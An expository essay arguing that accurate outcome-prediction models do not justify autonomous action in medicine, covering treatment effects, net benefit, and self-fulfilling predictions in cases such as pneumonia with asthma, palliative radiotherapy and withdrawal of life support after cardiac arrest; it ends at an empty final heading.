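# Why accurate predictions do not justify autonomous action in high-stakes domains

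## What a prediction says and what a decision needs

An outcome prediction model estimates the chance that an event, such as death within a year, will happen to a person, based on what a hospital or agency currently knows about them. Doctors use such models to choose treatments, judges to decide on release before trial, and lenders to decide on loans. In an advisory system, a person receives the output and decides what to do. In an autonomous system, the output takes effect without a person approving each decision. A good decision depends on what difference the available actions would make, which a prediction of what will happen does not estimate. The accuracy of a system's predictions therefore does not by itself justify moving it from advice to autonomy, even if they are more accurate than those of the people who now decide.

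A surgeon needs more than an accurate risk of death to decide whether to operate. Suppose a model estimates that a patient with advanced cancer has a 70% chance of dying within three months, and about seventy of every hundred patients with the same record do die in that time. The surgeon must decide whether to operate to relieve the patient's symptoms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, mention a similar case in which a high risk of death is a reason to avoid surgery and give supportive care. In a patient with a severe infection, the same 70% could be the reason to start treatment within the hour. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that a doctor may hold back if the prognosis is poor even with treatment, and that treatment may be unnecessary if the risk without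 it is low.

### Measures of accuracy

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random person who has the event scored higher than a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

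A model can rank patients well and still misjudge their risks. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Yet there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied, so it underestimated the women's risks. The AUC depends only on ranking, so it does not reflect this error. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would not change, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would be given a risk of about 1% and advised against the more extensive operation.

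Three further measures require a threshold, a risk above which the model counts a person as positive. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. It missed 20 women with cancer and correctly left 296 with benign tumours unflagged. That makes a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64% and a positive predictive value of 72%. Of the three, only the positive predictive value tells a doctor how likely an alert is to be correct, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated among people grouped by outcome, which the doctor does not yet know.

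Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the event is. The review *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening the general population for type 1 diabetes, which about 0.55% of people have, with a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. In a population of 200,000 the counts come out like this:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
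|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,045 | 9,945 | 10,990 |
| No alert | 55 | 188,955 | 189,010 |
| Total | 1,100 | 198,900 | 200,000 |

Fewer than one alert in ten is correct, even though the model has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Any model that reaches both values at some threshold has an AUC above 0.90. If half the population had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 95% of alerts correct.

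The AUC correctly measures how well a model ranks cases, whether the event is rare or common. Some researchers conclude that it is misleading for rare events, but Van Calster and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right. They do say that no AUC value could show that a model is useful. A low positive predictive value does not settle whether a model is useful either. Ten false alerts for every case found may be well worth accepting if each alert leads to a cheap blood test, although they use up staff time. The same ratio would be disastrous if each alert led to an operation.

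In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) object that statisticians, economists and computer scientists have commonly treated prediction as a self-contained problem, choosing the model whose predictions are closest to the outcomes without asking how well it serves the decision.

### Risk and treatment effect

The treatment effect is the difference between a person's expected outcome with the treatment and without it. When the outcome is an event to avoid, the effect is the risk without treatment minus the risk with it. Two other quantities matter to the decision: how bad the treatment itself is for the patient, counting side effects, inconvenience and cost, and how much the patient values avoiding the event. Together they give a rule. Treat when

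(risk untreated − risk treated) × value of avoiding the event > harm of treating.

*Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) states the same rule more compactly. Dividing both sides by the value of avoiding the event turns the right-hand side into a threshold in percentage points, which is the smallest reduction in risk for which this patient would accept this treatment. A patient who would be undecided about a treatment that cut the risk of death by 5 percentage points regards death as about 20 times worse than the treatment.

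Suppose patient A has a 40% risk of death without a treatment and 39% with it, while patient B has a 10% risk without it and 4% with it. For both, going through the treatment is as bad as an extra 2 percentage points of risk. A doctor who ranks patients by their risk without treatment would treat A first. But treatment lowers A's risk by only 1 point, which is less than the 2-point burden, so A ends up worse off, while B's risk falls by 6 points, which more than makes up for the burden. A doctor who ranks patients by the treatment's net effect would correctly treat B and not A. The predicted risks of 40% and 10% were both correct, so a more accurate risk model would have led the first doctor to the same wrong choice.

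The patients' wishes could change the right decision even if every prediction stayed the same. A should have the treatment if A hardly minded it and put its harm at half a point, and B should refuse it if B dreaded it and put the harm at 7 points.

Ranking patients by risk works when the treatment removes about the same proportion of everyone's risk. A drug that cut each patient's risk by a quarter would take A from 40% to 30% and B from 10% to 7.5%, so A would gain more. Whether real treatments behave this way depends on where the risk comes from. Statins, for instance, lower LDL cholesterol. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a modelling study of Chinese populations, compares people aged 40 to 60 on whom a risk rule and a benefit rule disagree. Those with lower risk but a larger expected benefit had an average LDL cholesterol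 of 4.0 mmol/L and an average systolic blood pressure of 145 mmHg. Those with higher risk but a smaller expected benefit averaged 2.4 mmol/L and 165 mmHg, and their risk came largely from factors that statins do not treat, such as high blood pressure.

Selecting patients by blood pressure and selecting them by estimated benefit can lead to very different results. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a reanalysis of SPRINT, a randomised trial of intensive blood pressure control. Intensive control lowered cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points among people selected because their systolic pressure was 130 or higher, and by 9.36 points among people selected for their estimated benefit. Some of this difference is expected, because a group chosen for its estimated benefit should benefit more, but that leaves much of the fivefold difference unexplained.

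Skill at predicting outcomes also does not carry over to predicting effects. In *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 patients with known treatment benefits and fitted two models. The first model explained 33% of the variation in outcomes and 32% of the variation in treatment benefit, while the second explained 26% and 95%. The first model included more of the patient characteristics that drove outcomes, but it lacked a term for one characteristic that changed how well the treatment worked. A developer who chose the model that better predicted outcomes, as is usual, would have chosen the one that was much worse at predicting treatment benefit.

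A serious practical objection is that treatment effects are much harder to estimate than risks, because each patient either gets the treatment or does not, so nobody observes an individual effect. Risk estimates have problems too, since the records behind most models already reflect past treatment. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested how much the difficulty of estimating effects matters. It used data from five randomised trials of capital grants to very poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. It compared giving the help to those at highest risk, to those with the largest estimated effect, and at random. Choosing by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, although the confidence intervals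 overlapped in every trial. Choosing by estimated effect clearly beat choosing by risk only in the trial of small classes. In the other trials, there were too few data or too little detail to show who would benefit. When Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate accurate estimates of effect, choosing by effect did best in all five trials.

Risk is therefore a tolerable basis for deciding whom to help when help is scarce, nearly harmless, and would otherwise be given out by lottery. When a treatment can hurt people, doing better than a lottery is not enough to justify using it. Treating A would be a mistake even if choosing at random would be worse.

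Sometimes a treatment's effect is so clear that a risk estimate adds nothing. Vickers and colleagues noted in 2007 that no one would consult a model before giving antibiotics for bacterial meningitis, because they are highly effective and carry little risk.

### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and a co-author, Elkin, introduced in a 2006 paper, is the best-known attempt to bring consequences into the evaluation of prediction models. It rests on an older idea from Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out in 1975 how probable a disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. The formulas in *The threshold model revisited* compare the expected value of treating with that of not treating, and the two are equal when

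t / (1 − t) = harm of treating a person without the disease / benefit of treating a person with it,

where t is the threshold probability. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are then 1 to 9, which means that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Net benefit uses those odds as an exchange rate between true and false positives:

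net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of people. For ADNEX at a threshold of 10% this gives 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. The number means little until one compares it with the simple alternatives. Operating extensively on no one scores 0. Operating extensively on every woman scores 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9, or 0.43. So a model with an AUC of 0.91 improves on the crudest possible policy by about 0.014, which is the equivalent of sparing 13 women in every hundred an unnecessary extensive operation without missing any cancers. That is well worth having, though nobody could have read it off the AUC. A decision curve plots the comparison over a range of reasonable thresholds.

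The formula implies that net benefit is above zero exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses this fact to explain the curves to clinicians. The diabetes alerts in the table are correct 9.5% of the time, so their net benefit is positive if the follow-up justifies a threshold of 5% and negative if it requires 20%.

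Net benefit improves on accuracy as a measure, but it gives every true positive the same credit. It therefore assumes that acting on a true positive helps, and helps about equally each time. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 guide that most decision curves include the treatment effect only implicitly, through the threshold. Their example is a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. The threshold is then a 10% risk of heart attack, because cutting that risk by a tenth lowers it by 1 percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Both thresholds assume that the drug cuts risk by the same proportion for everyone.

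The assumption is fairly mild for ADNEX, because the tumour is already there and surgeons have reason to think that the more extensive operation helps when it is malignant. For a forecast of death, the assumption can be false. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients like A and 1,000 like B. In a trial of all of them, the treatment would reduce deaths from 500 to 430, a relative reduction of 14%. If doctors apply that 14% to everyone and the treatment's harm is 2 percentage points, the risk threshold for treatment is about 14%, or odds of 1 to 6. A perfectly calibrated risk model then flags all the A patients and none of the B patients. The model does best on the decision curve, with a net benefit of 400/2,000 − (600/2,000) × 1/6, or 0.15, against 0.125 for treating everyone and 0 for treating no one.

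Counting what actually happens to the patients reverses the order. Treating the A patients prevents 10 deaths but imposes a burden as bad as 20 deaths. Treating everyone prevents 70 deaths, with a burden as bad as 40. Treating only the B patients, whom the model does not select, is the best policy because it prevents 60 deaths with a burden as bad as 20.

The 2007 method avoids the error by counting events prevented instead of true positives. Vickers and colleagues define net benefit as the fall in the event rate minus the treatment rate times the patient's threshold. They estimate it from randomised trials, using the patients whose random assignment matched what the model would have recommended. They applied the method to a model of the benefit of chemotherapy after surgery for colorectal cancer, with data on 3,302 patients from seven trials. With the same model and patients, the results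 depended on the preferences they assumed. Following the model gave better results on average if patients required a moderate gain to accept chemotherapy, but worse results if they would accept it for a very small gain or only for a very large one. At best, using the model was equivalent to cutting treatments by 25% with no rise in deaths or recurrences. At worst, it was equivalent to one additional death or recurrence for every 143 patients.

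### From advice to action

Someone has to supply the treatment effect, the harm and the patient's values. Who supplies them depends on how far the system moves from advising toward acting.

If the system only shows a score, the clinician supplies all three. A doctor who sees "40%" beside patient A's name, and knows that the treatment does little for patients like A, can decide not to give it.

When a system recommends a treatment, its designers have already chosen a threshold and so judged how harms compare with benefits. Reasonable people differ widely on that judgment. According to Van Calster and colleagues, clinicians in different countries would accept thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, or from nineteen false positives for each true positive to three for every two. A recommendation fixed at 10% applies the same trade-off to every woman. Guidelines already do this without AI.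 Dominitz and Manski cite American advice to consider a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%, and they warn that a single conventional threshold may work poorly when the best threshold varies between patients or the model is imperfect. However, a doctor and patient can still disagree with a recommendation.

A system that acts unless someone vetoes it is already autonomous, because no one has to approve its decisions. For example, the system might place an order that goes through at noon if no one cancels it. How much the veto protects patients depends on whether the person holding it has the time and information to use it. It also depends on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

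If the system acts alone, it applies its designers' assumptions about effects, harms and values to every patient it treats, including those who would have refused. It gives patient A the harmful treatment based on the accurate 40% prediction.

The model's AUC and calibration can be identical at all four steps, so a hospital cannot use them to decide which step is acceptable. A human decision-maker adds little when the effect of acting is well established, the harm is small and nearly everyone wants the same thing, so this is not an argument against autonomy in those cases.

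### Validating a model and testing its use

Validation compares a model's predictions with what happened. In a prospective validation, which researchers regard as the best test of accuracy, they record predictions for new patients under a protocol fixed in advance and later check them against the outcomes. In a randomised trial of a model's use, researchers randomly assign patients to receive care with or without the model, then compare how the two groups fared. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) recommends cluster trials, in which researchers randomly assign the model to whole groups of clinicians.

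In the hospital with 2,000 patients, the risk model validates perfectly before anyone uses it, correctly predicting 400 deaths among the A patients and 100 among the B patients. The hospital then starts treating everyone the model flags, and deaths among the A patients fall to 390. Calibration still looks excellent in a second validation with the model in use, because the predicted death rate for these patients is 40% and the observed rate is 39%. Yet a thousand people have received a treatment that did them more harm than good. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients. More data or a more flexible algorithm would not help, because checking predictions against outcomes cannot show what would have happened to the same patients under a different policy.

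A trial can supply it, on average, because the control group is treated under the old policy. The trial also tests whether clinicians look at the score, whether they change what they do, and whether the change helps patients. But the researchers have to measure the right things. If they counted only deaths in this hospital, they would find 490 with the model and 500 without it, and would call the model a success. They would see the loss only if they also counted the burden of treatment. Patients weigh that burden differently, so van Amsterdam and colleagues want such trials to take individual preferences into account.

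Trials of this kind are slow and expensive. A cheaper substitute is to reanalyse an ordinary treatment trial, as in the colorectal cancer example, and compare outcomes among patients whose random assignment matched the model's advice. This estimates what the policy would achieve if every clinician followed it, which they may not do. Clinicians' departures from the advice also limit what a hospital can infer from a trial when it moves from advice to action. A trial in which doctors saw a score and often overruled it tests the doctors and the score together. If the hospital then lets the system place orders itself, it loses those doctors' corrections, and no group of patients in the trial was treated that way.

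## Predictions that depend on past treatment: pneumonia, radiotherapy and cardiac arrest

Developers usually fit outcome prediction models to the records of patients whom doctors were already treating. Death rates in those records reflect both how ill the patients were and how doctors treated them. If a hospital then uses the model to change treatment, it changes something the predictions depended on. Patients can be harmed even if nobody made a statistical error, and the usual accuracy checks sometimes make the harm look like an improvement.

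### Pneumonia and asthma

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that derived if-then rules. The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely stay at home, where treatment is cheaper and people with a mild case are usually more comfortable. They had the records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 hospitals, and about 11% of these patients died. They built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

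The most important measure for deciding whom to send home was how many of the predicted survivors died, and the models did well on it. Seven of the eight models could identify the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, of whom at most about two died. Among the safest 30%, fewer than 1.5% died.

However, all of these patients had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that someone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly and explained that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly chose who went home. Such a trial would be unethical, because some severely ill patients would be sent home and do worse. They concluded that high accuracy was probably necessary for a useful decision aid but not sufficient.

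The assumption was dangerous for patients with asthma. The 1997 paper does not mention this, but Richard Caruana, one of its authors, described it later with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The rule-based program had learned from one of the project's data sets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. Caruana also points out in *Transparent ML* (2017) that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

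If a hospital had used such a score to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthma patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their scores. Suppose 5% of them died with intensive care and 20% would have died at home. A model that predicted a 5% risk would be accurate for the asthma patients in the hospital's records, but sending them home because of that prediction would quadruple their death rate. More records of the same kind would only have made the researchers more confident in the 5% estimate.

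The neural network was the most accurate model the researchers had for their planned clinical trial. On one data set it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. They chose logistic regression anyway. It also treated asthma as protective, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. They knew ways to correct the neural network for asthma too, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they could not see. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend keeping pregnant women out of hospital.

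That worry seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of model to the same 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, and it showed each characteristic's effect in a separate graph. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had picked up similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-based program had produced no rules about either.

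Past treatment can also make patients' risk look higher than it needs to be. In the newer model, the risk of death jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat people over 85 differently and so raise their risk, although the estimates at that age are uncertain and the jump may not be real. If doctors do less for people over 85, a model fitted to the records will predict a high risk for these patients, and a doctor who takes that as a sign that treatment is futile will do even less.

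A readable model makes such patterns easier to find, but someone still has to recognise them. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, whereas they would expect a high risk in people over 85, so a reviewer would probably leave that pattern unchanged. Correcting the model by hand also involves guesswork. An expert who changes the weight for asthma from negative to positive has to guess the risk of home treatment, because inpatient records do not contain it.

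### What an outcome prediction assumes

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die under the care they normally get, and the model's low figure is correct for that purpose. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthma patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

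Van Amsterdam and colleagues explain in *From algorithms to action* that an outcome prediction model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming that doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. But the model is usually introduced to change those decisions. Once they change, the old accuracy figures show only how well the model predicted outcomes under the previous treatment policy.

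Acting on a model's predictions can make them look less or more accurate, depending on which patients lose or gain treatment. If a hospital had sent the asthma patients home, they would have died more often than the model predicted, and anyone who compared predicted with actual deaths could have noticed. But if doctors withhold an effective treatment from people with a poor prognosis, those people die as predicted, and the model looks more accurate than before.

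Doctors do use some scores in this second way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment expected to be futile. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, also warn that an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for groups that have received poor care in the past. If doctors respond by withholding effective treatment, they prolong the neglect that made the outcomes poor.

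### A worked case: radiotherapy

The main example in that paper is a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to treat only those likely to live longest, reasoning that the side effects are worth bearing only for someone with time left. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model correctly gives these patients a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, according to a 1966 study that the paper cites, so the centre has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

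An invented example shows what a monitoring team would see. Of 200 patients, half have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival in the fast-growing group from 20% to 40%. In the slow-growing group, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy.

| Survivors at six months | Fast-growing (100 patients) | Slow-growing (100 patients) | All 200 |
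|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy: treat everyone | 40 | 70 | 110 (55%) |
| New rule: treat only slow-growing | 20 | 70 | 90 (45%) |

The new rule leads to 20 more deaths. The AUC is calculated here with survival as the event, so a good model gives higher scores to survivors than to those who die. This model gives only two scores, a high one for slow-growing tumours and a low one for fast-growing tumours. In that case, the AUC is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of survivors with the high score) and specificity (the share of deaths with the low score), as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in an earlier version of the paper.

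Under the old policy, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 90 who died had fast-growing ones:

AUC = ½ × (70/110 + 60/90) = ½ × (0.636 + 0.667) ≈ 0.65.

Under the new rule, 70 of the 90 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 110 who died had fast-growing ones:

AUC = ½ × (70/90 + 80/110) = ½ × (0.778 + 0.727) ≈ 0.75.

The model has not changed, but its AUC rises by 0.10 because the patients with low scores now die more often, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. A team that monitored only the AUC would report that the model worked better in use than in development.

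The centre could have reduced overtreatment safely by treating only the fast-growing tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 55%, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival. The AUC would have stayed at 0.65, so anyone who compared the two rules by AUC would have preferred the one that lowered survival.

A calibration check would have revealed a problem in this case, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% survive under the new rule. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and a team that found the discrepancy might well conclude that the model was out of date and needed new data.

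### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues turn the example into a general result. Let π₀ be the old treatment policy and π the new one, which gives treatment to everyone whose predicted probability exceeds some threshold. They call a model, together with its threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before:

AUC(π) ≥ AUC(π₀).

They call the model harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. When the outcome is survival, this means that

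P(survival | group, π) < P(survival | group, π₀).

The two definitions are independent of each other, so a model can meet both, either or neither. The radiotherapy model meets both.

The theory covers patients who fall into two groups, such as fast-growing and slow-growing tumours. It assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, while the new one treats only one of the groups. Treatment therefore changes for just one group. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened, so either the group with better outcomes improved or the group with worse outcomes deteriorated. The old policy shows which group's treatment changed, and that is enough to tell benefit from harm:

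| New rule | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those likely to do well | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat those likely to do well | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat those at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat those at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the first row. Sending asthma patients home belongs in the third row if hospital care counts as the treatment. Everyone in the records had received hospital care, the new rule would withhold it from people with low scores, and the AUC would fall as more of them died.

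The last row describes the most familiar use of risk scores, where a falling AUC is a good sign. Suppose no one takes a preventive drug, and 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people have a heart attack. The AUC is 0.66. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their heart attacks to 15. Total heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUC also falls, to 0.56, because the drug has made the two groups' risks more similar. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC, doctors would no longer know whom to treat, and the 15 prevented heart attacks would return.

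A model's original accuracy does not prevent any of this. If a treatment helps both groups and doctors start reserving it for patients predicted to do well, the model will be self-fulfilling whether its AUC in the old data was 0.6 or 0.9. Whether it is harmful depends only on who gains or loses treatment and how the treatment affects them. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models with treatment effects of ordinary size, including cases where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some of them, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

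Their other main result concerns calibration. Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated in the old data and still perfectly calibrated after deployment. Each group's actual survival must then be the same under both policies, since both match the same prediction. For any group, the change in survival is

(change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on survival).

If the change is zero, one of the two factors must be zero. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or it changed without affecting survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

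"Useless" is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the medical centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated and 100 patients would have avoided side effects. The theorem also requires exact calibration, which no real study can establish.

The assumption that the old policy was uniform matters most in practice, because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and the table does not apply when they treat only some patients. Suppose that treatment raises survival from 20% to 40% in one group and from 60% to 80% in another of equal size, and that doctors used to treat a random half of each. Survival was then 30% in the first group and 70% in the second. A new rule treats only the second group, which has the better prognosis, and survival becomes 20% and 80%. The AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but overall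 survival stays at 50% because the gain in the second group equals the loss in the first. The AUC would still rise if the treatment worked slightly better in one group than in the other, but overall survival would fall if that was the first group and rise if it was the second.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave it to later work to extend their results to mixed past policies, characteristics with more than two values and rules without a threshold. They offer the table as a way to find out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper test, not as a way to evaluate new models. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) work out the conditions under which researchers can estimate the effect of deploying a model before seeing any outcomes under the new policy. The theory is still young, and in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen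 (2025) call on researchers to investigate such predictions and find ways to manage them.

### Retraining on the results

When a model becomes less accurate, the standard remedy is to retrain it on recent data. But if the model's own use changed the data, retraining can make the harm permanent. At the medical centre, a retrained model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is now correct. The centre would continue to leave these patients untreated, 20% would survive, and the model would be well calibrated at every later check.

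Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of feedback a general theory in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on D(θ), so retraining does not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, and γ and β describe the shape of the error function. They also showed that a stable model need not be optimal.

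Stability and optimality both concern prediction error, and the retrained radiotherapy model achieves both. Suppose the centre treats anyone with a predicted survival above 50%. Retraining leaves the model's predictions of 20% and 70% unchanged, so it is stable. For a calibrated prediction p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which gives 0.16 for fast-growing tumours and 0.21 for slow-growing ones, or 0.185 overall. The original model's error was 0.225 when the centre treated everyone. No model used with the same threshold can have an error below 0.185, so the retrained model is also optimal. Its error is low partly because most patients with fast-growing tumours die without treatment, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

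In other cases, repeated retraining never produces a stable model. Consider a group whose risk of a heart attack is 30% without a drug and 10% with it, in a clinic that treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so the clinic treats the group and the risk falls to 10%. The clinic fits the next model to those results. That model predicts 10%, so the clinic stops the drug and the risk returns to 30%. Each model is accurate for the period its data came from but wrong for the period in which the clinic uses it. The theorem does not apply here because a tiny change in the prediction near the threshold can switch treatment on or off for the whole group.

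### Withdrawing life support

Doctors who treat severe brain injuries have worried about self-fulfilling predictions for decades. Many patients remain in a coma after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest, and their doctors have to judge whether the brain will recover. If the outlook seems hopeless, doctors and family often agree to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. The record then shows a poor prognosis followed by death, whether or not the patient could have recovered.

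This can make a weak predictor look nearly perfect. Suppose 100 comatose patients have a certain warning sign on a brain test, and 10 of them would recover if doctors continued treatment. The doctors trust the sign and withdraw life support from 80 of the 100, without knowing which ones would recover. On average, eight of those 80 would have recovered, and all eight die. Of the other 20, two recover. A study of these records would find that the sign was wrong in 2% of patients, when the true figure is 10%. If the doctors withdrew life support from all 100, the study would find no errors.

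Several groups have tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest* (Elmer, Torres and colleagues, 2016) used data from a large North American trial to match patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support within 72 hours with similar patients whose doctors had continued it. The study estimated that, with continued treatment, 26% of the first group would have survived and 16% would have had a good functional recovery. Extrapolated to the United States, these figures imply about 2,300 additional deaths a year, including nearly 1,500 people who might have recovered well.

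May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019) reached a similar figure from a registry of 2,688 patients in 24 hospitals. Doctors withdrew life support from 17% within three days, and all of those patients died. According to the researchers' model, 19% of them would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued.

The evidence for traumatic brain injury is less hopeful. Sanders, Barber and colleagues (2024) studied patients who had died after withdrawal of life support in American trauma centres, and matched 80 of them with similar patients who had stayed on it. Of the 56 comparison patients they could follow for six months, 31 had died. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence. Continued treatment would therefore have given some of those who died after withdrawal a reasonable life, but many would have died anyway or survived with severe disability.

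All three estimates depend on matching patients by what was in the database. Doctors and families also act on things that may not be recorded, such as how a scan looked to a specialist or what the patient had said about living with a disability. If doctors withdrew life support from patients who were worse off in ways the database did not record, the estimates of recovery are too high. The two cardiac arrest studies agree, but this is only modest support because they used the same kind of method and could share the same bias.

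Better evidence on the tests' accuracy comes from places where doctors seldom withdraw life support. In Italy, Scarpino and colleagues (2019) followed comatose patients whose doctors did not withdraw treatment. The most severe findings on brain-wave recordings, brain scans and tests of the brain's response to nerve stimulation still predicted a poor outcome without false alarms. Youn and colleagues (2022) checked a European guideline's procedure on patients in South Korea, where withdrawal had long been rare. Every patient predicted to have a poor outcome had one, but the procedure left many others who did badly unclassified. So the accuracy of the strongest predictors does not depend on withdrawal, and self-fulfilling predictions are mainly a danger when doctors decide early or rely on weaker signs.

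Current guidelines are meant to keep doctors from acting on such evidence. In 2021, the European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine advised doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts and to make sure that sedatives are not causing the coma. Even then, doctors should consider a poor outcome likely only if the patient still shows little or no motor response and has at least two unfavourable signs. These signs include absent pupil and corneal reflexes, a severely abnormal brain-wave recording and extensive damage on a scan. If fewer than two are present, the advice is to keep observing and reassess. For bleeding in the brain, the American Heart Association said in 2022 that it is reasonable to postpone new limits on treatment until at least the second full day in hospital, unless the patient had already asked for them.

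These safeguards also affect how much a hospital can safely automate. Researchers could estimate how many patients might have recovered only because doctors had disagreed about treatment and kept some patients with a poor prognosis on life support. A system that withdrew treatment from everyone above a certain score would end those differences in treatment. In the example of the 100 patients, the apparent error rate would fall from 2% to zero, and no later record could show that ten people would have lived. An advisory score leads to the same result if every doctor follows it, but in practice some do not.

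### Prediction under intervention

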